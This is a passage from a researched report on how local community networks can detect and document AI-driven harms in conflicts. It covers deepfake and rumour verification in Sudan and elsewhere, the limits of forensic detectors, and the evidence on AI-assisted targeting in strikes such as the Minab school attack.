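Smith reports large gains in the South Sudanese camps. The share of residents who feel safe walking alone has risen from 60% at the start of the project to 92%, and the share who feel able to prevent atrocities has risen from 70% to 91%. These figures come from the implementer, whose own observers collected the data without a comparison group. Fighting may have eased for reasons unrelated to the project, and some residents may have given the answers they thought the observers wanted.

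CEPO's best-known success is also hard to assess. On 3 January 2021 it told the media that its network had recorded more than 2,450 civilian deaths. Two days later the government convened its national security committee and ordered a halt to road ambushes, cattle raids and communal clashes. The Ceasefire Centre believes the statement contributed to the order, and the timing is consistent with this, but the order is not evidence that the violence decreased.

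The Nigerian evidence is stronger because it includes a comparison. Search for Common Ground's *Early Warning / Early Response Mechanisms in Northern Nigeria* (2019), an evaluation of its work in Adamawa and Borno, compared communities that took part with others that did not. The evaluators surveyed more than 800 people in October 2017 and again in 2019, and judged the project "moderately to strongly effective". However, the project began in 2015, according to Search for Common Ground's *Final Evaluation* (2021), so the first survey was not a true baseline. The evaluators also did not assign communities to the project at random, so those that took part may have differed from the start. None of these evaluations measured AI-driven harm.

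### Three questions about an AI-driven harm

A report on a cattle raid mainly has to establish that the raid happened and who was hurt. For an AI-driven harm, the report must establish whether the harm happened, whether AI was involved, and which system and which use or failure was responsible.

Residents can often tell whether a reported harm happened. They know who fled, and they can ask a commander's relatives where he was when he supposedly made a recording. Sometimes they can tell whether AI was involved, as when a neighbour shows them the chatbot that recommended a mined road. More often they can only establish that a recording is false. They can rarely identify which AI system was involved, because that usually takes a company's records, a forensic examination or an agency's software contract.

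Even a report that seems clearly to involve AI may turn out not to. Suppose a clerk tells a mother that "the computer" has rejected her for food aid. A face-matching program may have failed to recognise her, the fingerprint reader may have been dirty, or the clerk may be using the machine as an excuse. She goes without food in all three cases, but only the first is a failure of AI.

A local network therefore needs technical partners. For example, the human rights organisation WITNESS runs the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which has connected journalists, fact-checkers and human rights defenders with forensic experts since March 2023. WITNESS says the force has supported people in Sudan, Ukraine, Ghana and several other countries.

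The experts can't always give an answer either. In one case from Sudan, a leaked walkie-talkie transmission allegedly captured military leaders ordering attacks on civilians. Tech Policy Press' *Five Real-World Failures Expose Need for Effective Detection of AI-Generated Media* explains that the detection tools failed because their training data included no walkie-talkie audio, and the analysts reported low confidence. A suspected deepfake of a Ghanaian politician also gave uncertain results, partly because of file compression and the man's darker skin. WITNESS (2025) notes that detection is highly accurate when someone speaks clearly to the camera without background noise, but that most manipulated media online is messier. The generators are also improving, and Tech Policy Press' *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* reports that detection continued to lag behind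 them in the force's 2025 cases.

A network should record the three answers separately and allow "unknown" for each. It could then record that a false order displaced 40 families and that nobody knows whether AI produced the order. The OECD monitor's entry on Boko Haram merged the three questions and so overstated the evidence.

### An illustrative code sheet

The following one-page sheet is an untested example. It lists eight events that a resident could observe without knowing anything about AI.

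| Code | What the resident observes | Evidence to keep | Urgency | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A recording of a known person giving an order or threat, which people close to them doubt | Original file; time received; what sounds wrong | At once if people are fleeing or arming, otherwise same day | Someone with safe access to the speaker, then an audio specialist |
| 2 | A picture or video of a supposed attack that local people say did not happen | File and caption; the place it claims to show | At once if people call for revenge, otherwise same day | A monitor at that place |
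| 3 | The same accusation against a group, arriving from many unknown accounts | Screenshots with account names and times | Same day | The coordinator, by comparing districts |
| 4 | A humiliating fake image of a named person | A written description; no further copies without the person's consent | Same day | A caseworker whom the person accepts |
| 5 | Aid staff turning someone away because "the system" rejected them | Date, office, reason given, any paper slip | Same day if the family has no food, otherwise within a week | The aid agency's complaints office |
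| 6 | Guards detaining someone after scanning a face or phone | A spoken account given later; no photographs at the checkpoint | At once | A lawyer or human rights officer |
| 7 | A strike on a building that residents knew as civilian | Time, use of the building, who was inside | At once | Casualty investigators |
| 8 | A chatbot or automated phone line giving dangerous advice | The question and the answer, in the original language | At once if it concerns roads or medicine | A speaker of the language, then the operator |

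The monitor who receives the commander's message would phone in code 1, report that people are packing, and mention the odd greeting. She would leave AI involvement as "unknown". The coordinator would ask an elder who can safely reach the commander whether the order is real, and ask monitors in other districts whether they have heard it. If the commander denies it, the radio station can broadcast his denial that night. A colleague could collect the original file the next day and send it to a forensic partner. If the partner finds nothing conclusive, the record still shows a false order and its consequences.

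Many events on the sheet will turn out not to involve AI. People forged photographs and armies bombed the wrong buildings long before they used AI. A network that already handles such events can add the codes with little extra work, whereas one set up only for AI would spend much of its time on cases outside its purpose. The sheet also needs a line for "other", because no one can foresee every harm.

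### Using local knowledge before harm occurs

Residents can help anticipate harms because they know what kind of falsehood would work. In the Nigerian districts where night grazing led to revenge attacks, a fake video of trampled crops would be most dangerous just before the harvest. A network could list such grievances, the rumours already going around and the dates when either might flare up. When several of these coincide, it could warn local leaders before anyone makes a fake.

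The network could also identify people whose voice in a single message could make the whole village leave, who might include the commander, a preacher or a radio presenter. Voices heard on air are easier to clone because anyone can record them. The network could agree with each of these people on a way to confirm an urgent message, such as a call to two known elders. If cloned voices then appear in the next district, the monitors will know whom to contact. Where people share phones, one forwarded message may reach a whole household, and a woman who shares her husband's phone may be unable to report a threat privately.

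Residents can use the same knowledge to raise questions that an agency has to settle before it introduces an AI system. If the agency plans an automated phone line about safe roads and food distribution, residents could ask which dialect it can recognize, who else will hear the answers on a shared phone and whom to call when it is wrong. If the agency also wants software to sort incoming complaints, they could ask how it would label a local dispute. HumAngle warns that AI may classify a conflict as ethnic when the people involved see it as competition over grazing routes, irrigation or taxes. If the agency relied on that label, it might send the wrong mediator.

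*SAFE AI* (McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) gives humanitarian agencies detailed guidance on such consultation. It advises them to ask communities about the problem before proposing AI, to pay participants for their time and to accept refusal as a legitimate outcome. Agency and community should agree on "red lines", things the system must never do. Local speakers should then test the finished system, because they can catch errors that don't show up in a supplier's figures. For example, a translation system can score well on average and still drop the "not" from "the road is not safe", an error that can get someone killed. The guidance also covers people who are affected by a system but never use it, including those it classifies from data about others.

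This advice is sensible, but it is not evidence that consultation prevents harm. Repeated workshops and interpreters also take time that an agency responding to a sudden displacement may not have. Smith advises building networks and trust during quiet periods, which would help because an existing network could answer the most urgent questions in days.

Nobody appears to have published a trial of a community network that reports AI-driven harms, or of local indicators that warn of them. The innovation foundation Nesta and its partners came closest when they involved communities in designing, developing and evaluating two AI prototypes for humanitarian work. One let Red Cross volunteers in Cameroon check COVID-19 rumours by text message and receive advice on how to respond. The other predicted which household goods families in Nepal would need after a crisis. The work shows that communities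 can take part before an AI tool is widely used, but it did not test whether residents could detect harms from such a tool.

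## Local detection of AI-made misinformation

In late October 2025 the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group that has been fighting Sudan's army since April 2023, captured the city of El Fasher in Darfur and killed many civilians. Within days, people in several countries were sharing an AI-generated picture of a terrified mother shielding her child from two gunmen.

According to the Thomson Foundation's *Information Manipulation in Sudan*, Khoubaib Ben Ziou, a digital producer at Al Jazeera who also makes AI art, first posted the picture in an Instagram video and stated that it was AI-generated. Accounts aligned with the RSF then passed it to widely followed international users, who shared it in good faith as a scene from El Fasher. On 29 October, the Arabic fact-checking platform Misbar traced it to Ben Ziou. RSF supporters could now point to a fake atrocity picture when they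 dismissed real footage from the city.

There is strong evidence for the picture's origin because the artist labelled it himself. It is harder to establish who spread it first, since opponents of the RSF had their own reasons to share it. The picture's known reach is modest. The news agency AFP counted about 800 shares by November, and a TikTok video that used the exposed fake to cast doubt on reports from El Fasher had a reach of only 1,136.

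People in El Fasher were poorly positioned to detect this picture. It started on Instagram and spread mostly abroad, where a fact-checker could find the original. Local listeners are more useful when a false item spreads through channels that outsiders can't search, or contains a claim about a place they know.

### Private groups, radio and markets

Sudan Tribune's *Disinformation and deepfakes emerge as silent killers in Sudan’s digital war* (2026) describes urgent warnings in WhatsApp groups that RSF convoys were on their way to commit atrocities. Some came with fabricated recordings of explosions or of women crying for help. The newspaper reports that on one night in mid-May 2023, coordinated rumours caused more than 15,000 people to flee parts of Khartoum North and Omdurman, and that looters then emptied their homes. It gives no source for that number and does not say whether AI produced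 the recordings. They could have been made without AI, for example from a film soundtrack.

The peacebuilding organisation Build Up monitors Sudanese social media by tracking keywords and accounts, but its *Sudan Monthly Social Media Report* (2025) covers only public posts on Facebook, X and TikTok. Its analysts would not see a warning about a road sent to a WhatsApp group until someone copied it to a public page. A member of the group would receive it at once and could phone a cousin who lives along the road to check it.

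Rumours also travel by word of mouth. Even before the war, about two-thirds of Sudanese had no internet access, according to World Bank figures cited in Daily Sabah's *Social media fuels Sudan’s civil war, humanitarian crisis*. ACAPS's *Digital harms in conflict zones* (2025) reports that a month-long blackout cut off 30 million people in February 2024. When people at a market stall retell what a cloned voice said, a detector has no file to examine, but a listener can still write down the claim, the name of the supposed speaker and what people plan to do about it.

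Smith recommends listening where people already talk freely, such as tea rooms, markets and radio call-in programmes. A radio presenter can answer a rumour immediately, but the caller who raises it also spreads it to the whole district.

Residents are often better than outsiders at recognising a threat in ordinary words. Megatrends Afrika's *The Weaponization of Social Media in Sudan's War* explains that influencers in Sudan's war often speak Sudanese dialect and refer to grievances from the colonial period. Build Up's *London Reports Launch* (2026) cites the phrase "social incubators", which presents civilian neighbourhoods as havens for fighters in order to justify destroying them. A filter for violent language would miss this phrase. The meaning of other words depends on whom the speaker is describing. "Janjaweed" is the historical name of Arab militias that committed atrocities in Darfur,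 but the Thomson Foundation found people applying it to whole communities that they associate with the RSF.

Software can search for a coded phrase once somebody has explained it, so residents don't have to read every post. They would mainly keep the list of phrases up to date and say which uses are harmless.

### The communal kitchen in Khartoum

In 2024 a false claim spread on Facebook that a communal kitchen in Khartoum was feeding soldiers from one of the warring sides. Within hours, attackers killed the people who ran it, according to *Strengthening Sudan's humanitarian information environment with AI*, by CDAC Network, which works on communication with people in crises. The article does not say that AI was involved, but it describes disinformation in Sudan in general as "fuelled by AI", so a hurried reader could easily count the killings as an AI-driven harm. A careful record would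 list a false claim and a deadly attack, with AI involvement unknown.

The Thomson Foundation describes what may be the same attack. Its informant worked closely with the Emergency Response Rooms, the volunteer groups that run many of Sudan's kitchens. A drone killed six volunteers and three children at a kitchen in the Shambat area within 48 hours of a Facebook post that accused volunteers there of collaborating with the RSF. In one passage the Foundation attributes the post to an influencer affiliated with the army, and in another to an army officer. The timing suggests that the post contributed to the attack but doesn't prove it. Someone may have chosen the target first and posted the accusation to justify the strike.

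In either case the post was a warning. A monitoring team abroad could have found it, since it was public, but it might not have stood out. In September and October 2025 alone, the Thomson Foundation counted 6,348 posts that it classified as information manipulation about Sudan. The volunteers knew who ate at their kitchen and that people gathered there at regular times. They could have closed it for some days or moved it without finding out who or what had written the post, though people would have gone hungry.

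### Acting without knowing whether AI was involved

Residents mostly judge a message by whether its claims are true. They may know, for example, that the bridge in a video crosses a different river from the one named. Forensic specialists examine the file for traces of how it was made. Both can be right even when their answers differ, because a genuine recording can contain a lie and a synthetic voice can read out a true evacuation notice.

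For an immediate response, whether a claim is true usually matters more than where the file came from. Most false items don't involve AI. BOOM, an Indian fact-checking organisation, classified 219 of the items it debunked in 2025 as AI-generated, or 20.5% of the total, up from 8.35% in 2024. A perfect AI detector would have missed the rest, about four in five. Fact-checkers choose what to check, so these figures may not represent all misinformation in India, and the mix in Sudan may differ. But old footage from Gaza, Ukraine and Libya has also circulated widely as news from Sudan.

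Residents can also be wrong, and a mistaken reassurance can be as dangerous as a false alarm. In December 2023, pro-army pages celebrated a decisive victory at Wad Madani, and a woman named Suha and her three brothers stayed in their home there. Sudan Tribune reports that by the next morning the army had withdrawn and the city had fallen. The four fled on foot to an army-held town, where military intelligence detained them. A network that wrongly dismissed a warning of attack could also lead people to stay in danger.

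Some rumours are false but still point to a real danger. In northern Sudan, a campaign publicised a "strange faces law" aimed at people from Darfur. The Thomson Foundation found that no such law existed, but the campaign led to detentions and harassment. A Darfuri traveller who read a correction saying only that the law did not exist might have gone to a checkpoint where the guards believed it did.

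It would therefore be safer for a network to broadcast what it has checked than to just call a claim "false". It might say that two monitors saw no vehicles on the north road at nine o'clock and that nobody has checked the river crossing. Families can then decide for themselves and will know when the information is out of date.

### Results from existing networks

The Sentinel Project, a small Toronto nonprofit, checks rumours through a platform called WikiRumours. It began in Kenya with a pilot, Una Hakika (Swahili for "are you sure?"), which enrolled 18,000 people by text message, and later expanded to Uganda, South Sudan and eastern Congo. *The Sentinel Project for Genocide Prevention*, a case study Ayala Iacucci wrote for one of the project's funders, describes how it works.

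WikiRumours relies on crowdsourcing, backed by about 400 trained local ambassadors. A subscriber reports a rumour by text message, WhatsApp or another familiar channel. A moderator asks trusted people near the place, marks the rumour as confirmed or probably true or false, and sends the answer back the same way. When people outside Goma, in eastern Congo, reported that fighters were retaking part of the city, the team asked its contacts that night and by about one in the morning had established that the reports were actually about attacks in a nearby national park.

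The team has also tried to counter rumours before they spread. Before Congo's 2023 election, it looked for claims that might keep people from voting and sent verified information by text message and social media. The project leader says this averted unrest in the city of Bunia, but nobody can know what would have happened without the messages.

From 2020 to 2022, subscribers in South Sudan and Congo submitted more than 2,900 separate rumours, about four a day, and moderators verified 94.4% of them within 24 hours. Over a longer period, moderators on the Kenyan and South Sudanese platforms resolved about 80% of some 11,800 rumours, leaving more than 2,000 without even a tentative verdict. The two figures cover different places and periods, so both may be right. Neither measures whether the verdicts were correct or whether they kept anyone safe.

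The project's surveys don't measure an effect either. At the start, 41% of respondents said they had ever checked a rumour. Afterwards, 85% of subscribers believed that WikiRumours had helped to stop a harmful one. Ayala Iacucci calls this "unmistakable evidence" of changing behaviour, but the two questions were different, and only people who had chosen to subscribe answered the second. A better test would have repeated the question about checking rumours, both where the service ran and in similar places without it.

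On the Kenyan coast, Search for Common Ground and Build Up ran a more digital network around the 2022 election. "Social media listeners" in each county followed Facebook, TikTok and private WhatsApp groups, using keywords chosen with local knowledge. They worked with young mediators, who reported posts to the platforms or went to talk to the people involved. The mediators referred problems they could not handle to the electoral commission or the national body that deals with hate speech.

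According to Smith, the teams monitored over 3,000 TikTok videos and 90,000 Facebook posts, and identified and resolved almost 300 conflicts. The number of videos and posts measures effort, while the number of resolved conflicts is closer to a measure of results, but it comes from the organisation that ran the project. Smith does not say how many of the conflicts began online or how many might have died down on their own. She adds that official systems would have missed all of them, but confirming this would require comparing the cases with official records.

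CDAC's project in Sudan relies more on software. In August 2025 it began working with the technology firm Valent, whose AI model looks for networks of fake or coordinated accounts. CDAC Network's *Strengthening Sudan's information environment with AI* explains that the model does not fact-check individual posts. CDAC staff interpret its findings and send warnings to aid workers in Arabic and English.

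That October, members of the Emergency Response Rooms and Sudanese aid organisations met in Kampala to help design the tools. They had experience to draw on. CDAC Network's *Sudan’s information war* describes how volunteers, teachers and religious leaders were already verifying information about aid, mostly without support from international agencies.

CDAC Network's *Flooding the zone*, which reports on the pilot as of March 2026, acknowledges the tool's limits. Users could not see how the model reached its results. Local volunteers and international partners found that the results generally matched what they knew, but CDAC gives no error rate. The model could also assess only the networks it was already following, so it would miss a voice message that started in a family's WhatsApp group. CDAC says the analysis helped with matters from volunteer safety to planning, but gives no figures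 for these effects.

Even so, a kitchen's volunteers could use the tool to learn whether coordinated accounts are repeating an accusation, which they can't easily find out for themselves. Without the tool, they might dismiss the accusation as one man's grudge when fifty such accounts are repeating it.

### Tip lines and expert services

India's Deepfakes Analysis Unit takes suspicious files from the public through a WhatsApp tip line, which it opened in March 2024, weeks before a national election. *Year of elections* (Raina, 2024), written by the unit's head, describes the procedure. Staff review each audio or video file and, if they suspect AI, run it through several detection tools. When at least three tools indicate manipulation, they consult outside forensic experts. They then publish a report and send it to the person who submitted the file.

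WITNESS's *Overview of TRIED* summarises the first two years of the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force. The table compares the published figures for both services with those for WikiRumours.

| Service | Items received | Made with AI | Time to answer | No firm answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiRumours, South Sudan and Congo, 2020–2022 | More than 2,900 rumours | Not given | Within 24 hours for 94.4% | About 20%, but for Kenya and South Sudan over a longer period |
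| Deepfakes Analysis Unit, India, from March 2024 | "Hundreds" of audio and video files | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, first two years | Not given; 64% were audio and 30% came from Africa | Not given | Not given | Tools gave no reliable result in 36% |

Without response times, it is unclear whether either expert service could help a village that has to decide the same night. The 36% figure refers to cases in which some of the most advanced detection tools failed to give a reliable result. The experts may still have settled some of these in other ways, since in a third of all cases they used additional methods, such as examining a file's metadata or tracking related accounts. The figure also can't be applied to suspicious files in general, because people are more likely to ask for help with cases they couldn't resolve themselves.

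India's rule of three tools has a weakness in conflict settings. Raina says that AI-generated speech is harder to identify than video, especially when mixed with noise or music. If the tools miss a noisy fake, it may never reach experts who could recognise it. A conflict network would do better to also escalate a file when residents have strong reasons to doubt it, whatever the tools indicate.

Unlike most local networks, the Indian unit has a working contact at a company that makes voice-cloning software, ElevenLabs, which banned a series of users after the unit reported misuse. The best arrangement for a village is probably a national organisation that keeps such contacts and accepts files from many small networks.

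### Why detectors fail on files from conflicts

People in a conflict rarely have the clean recordings that detectors handle well. Messaging apps and social media compress uploaded files, which can erase the traces that detectors look for. *TRIED* (anlen and Wojciak, 2025) reports that some of the Force's experts declined cases because the quality was too low. A detector can also give one wrong answer for a whole file when the recording mixes real and synthetic voices.

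In Tech Policy Press, the same two researchers describe the Force's 2025 cases, which included a clip of Israeli strikes on a street in Tehran. Someone had filmed security-camera footage as it played on a monitor, so the copy lacked the original's metadata and much of its detail. Many detectors were also designed to analyse faces, so they are ineffective on explosions, fires and night-time fighting.

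Languages and faces that are rare in the training data cause further errors. Experts said the tools were less accurate on recordings in Khmer and Libyan Arabic because the developers had not trained them on either. Sometimes the experts didn't know the local language or context either, so they had to rely on the tool's answer and couldn't spot mistakes. Darker skin contributed to the uncertain result in WITNESS's Ghanaian case and could cause errors in many files from Sudan or South Sudan.

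Detectors also flag real footage as AI-generated. In Georgia, a tool flagged a video that the authorities used as evidence against protesters. The experts found that the supposed signs of AI were blurred sections and a red circle that someone had added to mark a detail. A network that relied on the tool alone would have wrongly labeled the video as fake.

Developers can fix some of these problems. After receiving noisy recordings from Sudan, India and Nigeria, some of the Force's teams updated their models to cope with background sound. WITNESS has also set up a regional force with Brazilian fact-checkers and forensic experts for Brazil's 2026 election, according to WITNESS's *Reality Check*. Local experts should be less likely to misread the language and context, although a similar force for Sudan would have much less money and fewer specialists.

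Residents can also help with the analysis, for instance by explaining the dialect. Experts can compare a suspicious recording with genuine speech by the same person, but such samples are hard to find for anyone who isn't famous. If the hypothetical village's radio station has kept its interviews with the commander, those may be the best samples available.

Voice comparison can also help detect a human impersonator, whom an AI detector cannot rule out. In another Georgian case, fact-checkers asked the Force whether a leaked call was AI-generated and whether the speaker was the named churchman. His parishioners might have had a useful opinion on the second question, though familiarity with his voice alone is weak evidence when the imitation is good.

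### Real footage that people call fake

Once people know that convincing fakes exist, they can dismiss real evidence as AI-generated. This helps people with something to hide, an advantage scholars call the "liar's dividend". The RSF and its allies dismissed evidence this way after the fall of El Fasher. Supporters of the army have done the same to sustain a rumour that the RSF's commander, Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, was dead. Sudan Tribune reports that when Dagalo appeared in an official video, a prominent pro-army commentator analysed his voice and movements and claimed that the footage showed an AI-generated robot or a surgically altered double.

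In Tech Policy Press, anlen and Wojciak say that mislabelling of authentic material as AI is growing even faster than AI manipulation. They give no counts, and a service for suspected fakes will naturally receive many disputed files, so the comparison is an informed impression. More convincingly, they argue that to show a recording is authentic, experts need evidence of where, when and by whom it was made, not just a detector's failure to find AI. Outside journalists can seldom collect this evidence. The French international relations institute Ifri (2026) notes that few reporters work in the field in Sudan.

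Residents can supply some of that evidence because they recognise streets, buildings and people. ACAPS cites an October 2025 Al Jazeera report about a Sudanese activist who saw his executed uncles in RSF videos from El Fasher. A relative's recognition is much harder to dismiss than a percentage from a detector, especially if other relatives independently identify the same men. A network should therefore collect reports of real recordings that people call fake, and ask those who recognise the place or the victims what they recognise and how.

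## Local evidence on AI-assisted targeting

Relatives can identify the victims of an air strike much as the Sudanese activist identified his uncles in the El Fasher videos, but they can't see any software that helped an army choose the target.

### How software contributes to a strike

An AI decision-support system sorts information and suggests actions to people, who make the decision. The US military's main system for planning strikes is the Maven Smart System, from the American company Palantir. In an invented example, its users are interested in a walled compound on the edge of a town.

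Computer-vision programs first search satellite images, video and radar data for possible targets. The Pentagon developed these programs as Project Maven, according to *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) by Airwars, a British research group that investigates civilian deaths in war. At the compound, the programs might pick out six trucks. The system combines this detection with older intelligence, such as a database entry that calls the compound a militia depot, while a language model such as Anthropic's Claude summarises relevant documents. The system can then suggest the compound as a target, rank it against others and help staff work out the fuel and weapons needed for an attack. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the system reduces hours or days of work to minutes.

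Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* explains that US doctrine then requires staff to confirm that each suggested target is a lawful military objective and that the information about it is current. A military lawyer reviews the proposal, a commander approves it, and analysts assess the results after the attack. But if the lawyer and the commander rely on the same outdated database entry, their reviews won't correct it.

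Residents might know that a militia left a building two years ago, that displaced families now live there and that the trucks outside deliver flour. Drone video may not show any of this, because flour trucks and ammunition trucks look alike from above and people who stay indoors don't appear. After a strike, residents also know who was inside, while an analyst looking at images may see only a collapsed roof.

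The software can also misidentify objects it detects. Airwars reports that Maven's accuracy can fall below 30% in desert terrain, where the weather can change the landscape abruptly. People review the detections and have other sources, so this figure for difficult conditions doesn't mean that 70% of strikes in deserts hit the wrong target.

Speed makes the review harder. The director of the agency that took over Project Maven said in 2025 that it could make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. He also said that a team of 20 using these systems had outperformed the 2,000 people who did the same work for the invasion of Iraq in 2003. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Steven Feldstein, a former US official, who says that operators now have very little time to confirm that a target is legitimate. Feldstein says that militaries mostly use the time saved on sorting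 to produce more targets, though in principle it could go into checking doubtful buildings.

### Ground surveys and military counts

The best comparisons of local evidence with military counts come from the war against the Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. Most of the strikes took place before AI played much part in targeting, so these comparisons offer only an analogy to AI-assisted strikes.

The best-known ground survey is *The Uncounted* (2017), by the journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal. They visited the sites of nearly 150 air strikes in northern Iraq, interviewed survivors and witnesses, photographed bomb fragments and studied satellite images. They also gave the US-led Coalition the locations of all 103 strikes they had identified in three areas that the Islamic State had held. They found that one Coalition strike in five had killed a civilian, while the Coalition had acknowledged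 civilian deaths in about one in 157 (89 of its more than 14,000 strikes in Iraq).

Khan and Gopal did not choose the three areas at random. The areas were populated, while many other Coalition strikes hit open country, so the rate for all of Iraq was probably lower than one in five. Some families may also have described dead fighters as civilians. But the survey's rate is 31 times the official one, and these problems would have to be enormous to explain the difference.

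In one of their cases, the Coalition bombed two houses in Mosul in September 2015, killing Basim Razzo's wife, daughter, brother and nephew, and posted a video of the attack online as the destruction of a car-bomb factory. The Coalition did not know that two families lived there. Any neighbour could have told it, but Mosul was under Islamic State control, and a neighbour who contacted the Coalition would have risked execution.

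Airwars has compared local claims with official figures on a much larger scale. Its researchers search local news and social media, much of it in Arabic, for reports of civilian deaths and check whether the Coalition declared strikes nearby. Their main estimate counts deaths that the Coalition has admitted and deaths that at least two credible sources reported near a known strike. For the campaign in Iraq and Syria that began in 2014, the estimate is roughly 8,200 to 13,200 civilian deaths, compared with about 1,400 acknowledged by the Coalition.

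Neither figure is a perfect standard for judging the other. Airwars works mostly from a distance, so it can miss deaths that nobody posted about and can struggle to tell fighters from civilians. Two sources may repeat the same rumour, and the Islamic State had reason to exaggerate. When several air forces bombed the same city, witnesses often couldn't tell whose aircraft they had seen.

The Coalition knew where and when it had dropped its bombs, which Airwars often did not, but it seldom interviewed people in the places it had bombed. Khan later obtained more than 1,300 of the US military's assessments of reported civilian deaths and found that investigators had visited the site in only one case and interviewed witnesses in only two. A low count from assessments like these is weak evidence that few people died. Neither side could produce the most reliable count alone, because it would combine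 the military's strike records with interviews on the ground.

### The death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

On the night of 2 February 2024, the United States attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone attack on an American base in Jordan. One strike hit a parked car a few metres from Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, and killed him. Airwars and The Independent investigated the case together. Al-Rawi's brother Anmar told Airwars that emergency workers found human remains by flashlight and that he had to identify them.

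The US military eventually acknowledged that it had killed a civilian. It sent al-Rawi's elder brother a letter of condolence dated 29 January 2025, and the Pentagon acknowledged one civilian casualty from the night's strikes in a review released that summer. Local reports had listed up to three civilian casualties, as well as up to five dead medical workers belonging to the Popular Mobilisation Forces, Iranian-backed militias partly integrated into the Iraqi state.

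The evidence that AI was involved comes from Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. Soon after the strikes, she told Bloomberg that the military had used computer vision to find possible threats, and Airwars reports that she said Project Maven had helped identify the targets. When Airwars and The Independent asked about al-Rawi, a military spokesperson first said there was "no indication that AI was used at any point" in the targeting, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of the 85 Moore had described.

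The first answer is not strong evidence that AI was absent. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of the military's assessments of civilian harm and says that they have not so far examined the technology behind the choice of target, so such an assessment would find no indication of AI even if it had been used. But Moore was speaking about the operation as a whole, and her statement doesn't establish what the software contributed to the attack on one car. The evidence justifies the question mark in Airwars's headline. The family could answer the first of the three questions about an AI-driven harm, and the only institution that could answer the other two said it had no way to do so.

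Better records could help investigators learn whether AI-generated intelligence was used in a strike. The agency behind Project Maven now has a standard label for intelligence products that AI generated. If the military kept any such label in the strike's file, an investigator could look it up years later. Residents could help by recording the exact time and place of the explosion, because investigators need both to match a death to a particular file.

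### The school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, stood beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC). The building had once belonged to the base, but between 2013 and 2016 it became a school, with a fence separating it from the base, three public entrances, a painted sports field, and blue and pink walls. Just Security says that satellite images showed these changes and that the school had been online for years. Albergotti notes that Reuters found it in Iranian business listings.

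The Defense Intelligence Agency, which supplies the US military with target data, still labelled the building as part of the base. On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the school during lessons. After the first hit, the principal reportedly moved pupils to a prayer room and phoned their parents to collect them. The next missile hit the prayer room. Just Security counted three missiles, while a UN fact-finding mission on Iran counted two.

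Local and outside counts of the dead in the Minab attack are close. Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, gives the Minab prosecutor's toll as 156, including 120 schoolchildren, although the listed categories add up to only 155. Airwars spent months checking public information and identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. It puts the full toll at 157 to 168, according to an Associated Press report quoted in Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*. The UN mission reported 157 dead, 123 of them children. This agreement is reassuring, but the counts may share sources, such as local lists of victims, and so may not be fully independent. Five months after the attack, the Pentagon had neither accepted responsibility nor released its findings.

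### Human error and reliance on AI

Reports available in March 2026 mostly attributed the mistake to people. Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, said that analysts had failed to notice changes in the satellite images or to add public information about the school to the target database. They said the military used AI mainly to identify unknown or moving targets. The base at Minab was a fixed site that had probably been on an American target list for years. Albergotti argued that AI would have been less likely to make this mistake, because it can process far more information than people and a simple internet search could have revealed the school.

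The argument is reasonable, but it concerns only what an AI system could have done if someone had asked it to look. A system that reads only the official database will repeat any error in it. Just Security warned at the time that software might have passed on the old label with "a false aura of analytical confidence". Officials had told reporters that an AI error was unlikely.

Bloomberg later gave a different account, citing people involved in the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises it. According to this account, military records still labelled the school as an IRGC facility, and the Maven Smart System included it among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day. Some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Specialists in preventing civilian harm did not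 assess the site, and Bloomberg linked this to staff cuts and decisions about the team's role. Bloomberg did not report that the software had ordered or carried out the attack.

The two accounts agree that the error began with people and an old record, but they conflict over whether AI helped select the school. Bloomberg's sources were closer to the inquiry, so their account deserves more weight. Still, they are anonymous, and officers under investigation may find it convenient to blame a machine. Even if their account is correct, the building might have been bombed without Maven, because it was already on file as a military site. In 1999 the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade without such a system, reportedly because of an outdated map. Maven may have mattered more by speeding up targeting. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which left less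 time to check each one.

The UN mission could reach its main finding without settling what role AI played. *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes* (Lotz, 2026) reports the mission's conclusion that the United States failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target. *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026), written for the campaigning site Antiwar.com, says the mission found that the United States had "intentionally targeted" the building. That wording could mislead, because the passages it quotes say that American forces aimed at the building and were reckless about what it was, but don't say that anyone knew it was full of children. Just Security had argued before the UN report that an error of this kind would probably fall short of a war crime under the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, because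 the treaty generally requires intent and knowledge.

The Pentagon had still not published its findings as of 26 November, according to O'Connor. In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Congress that the attack "correlated" with an American strike. In October, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to delay publication until after the midterm elections on 3 November, according to EconoTimes. The harm is established, and people close to the inquiry have described AI involvement, but the Pentagon has not confirmed that AI was involved.

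### Missing knowledge and knowledge with no route

In the Razzo case, the Coalition seems not to have known that two families lived in the houses. In Minab, an American analyst had noticed changes to the building. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, summarising a Los Angeles Times investigation, says the analyst recorded them in 2019 in a digital intelligence tool. That tool had no link to the official target database, and at least two other intelligence databases have never had one. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody corrected its entry.

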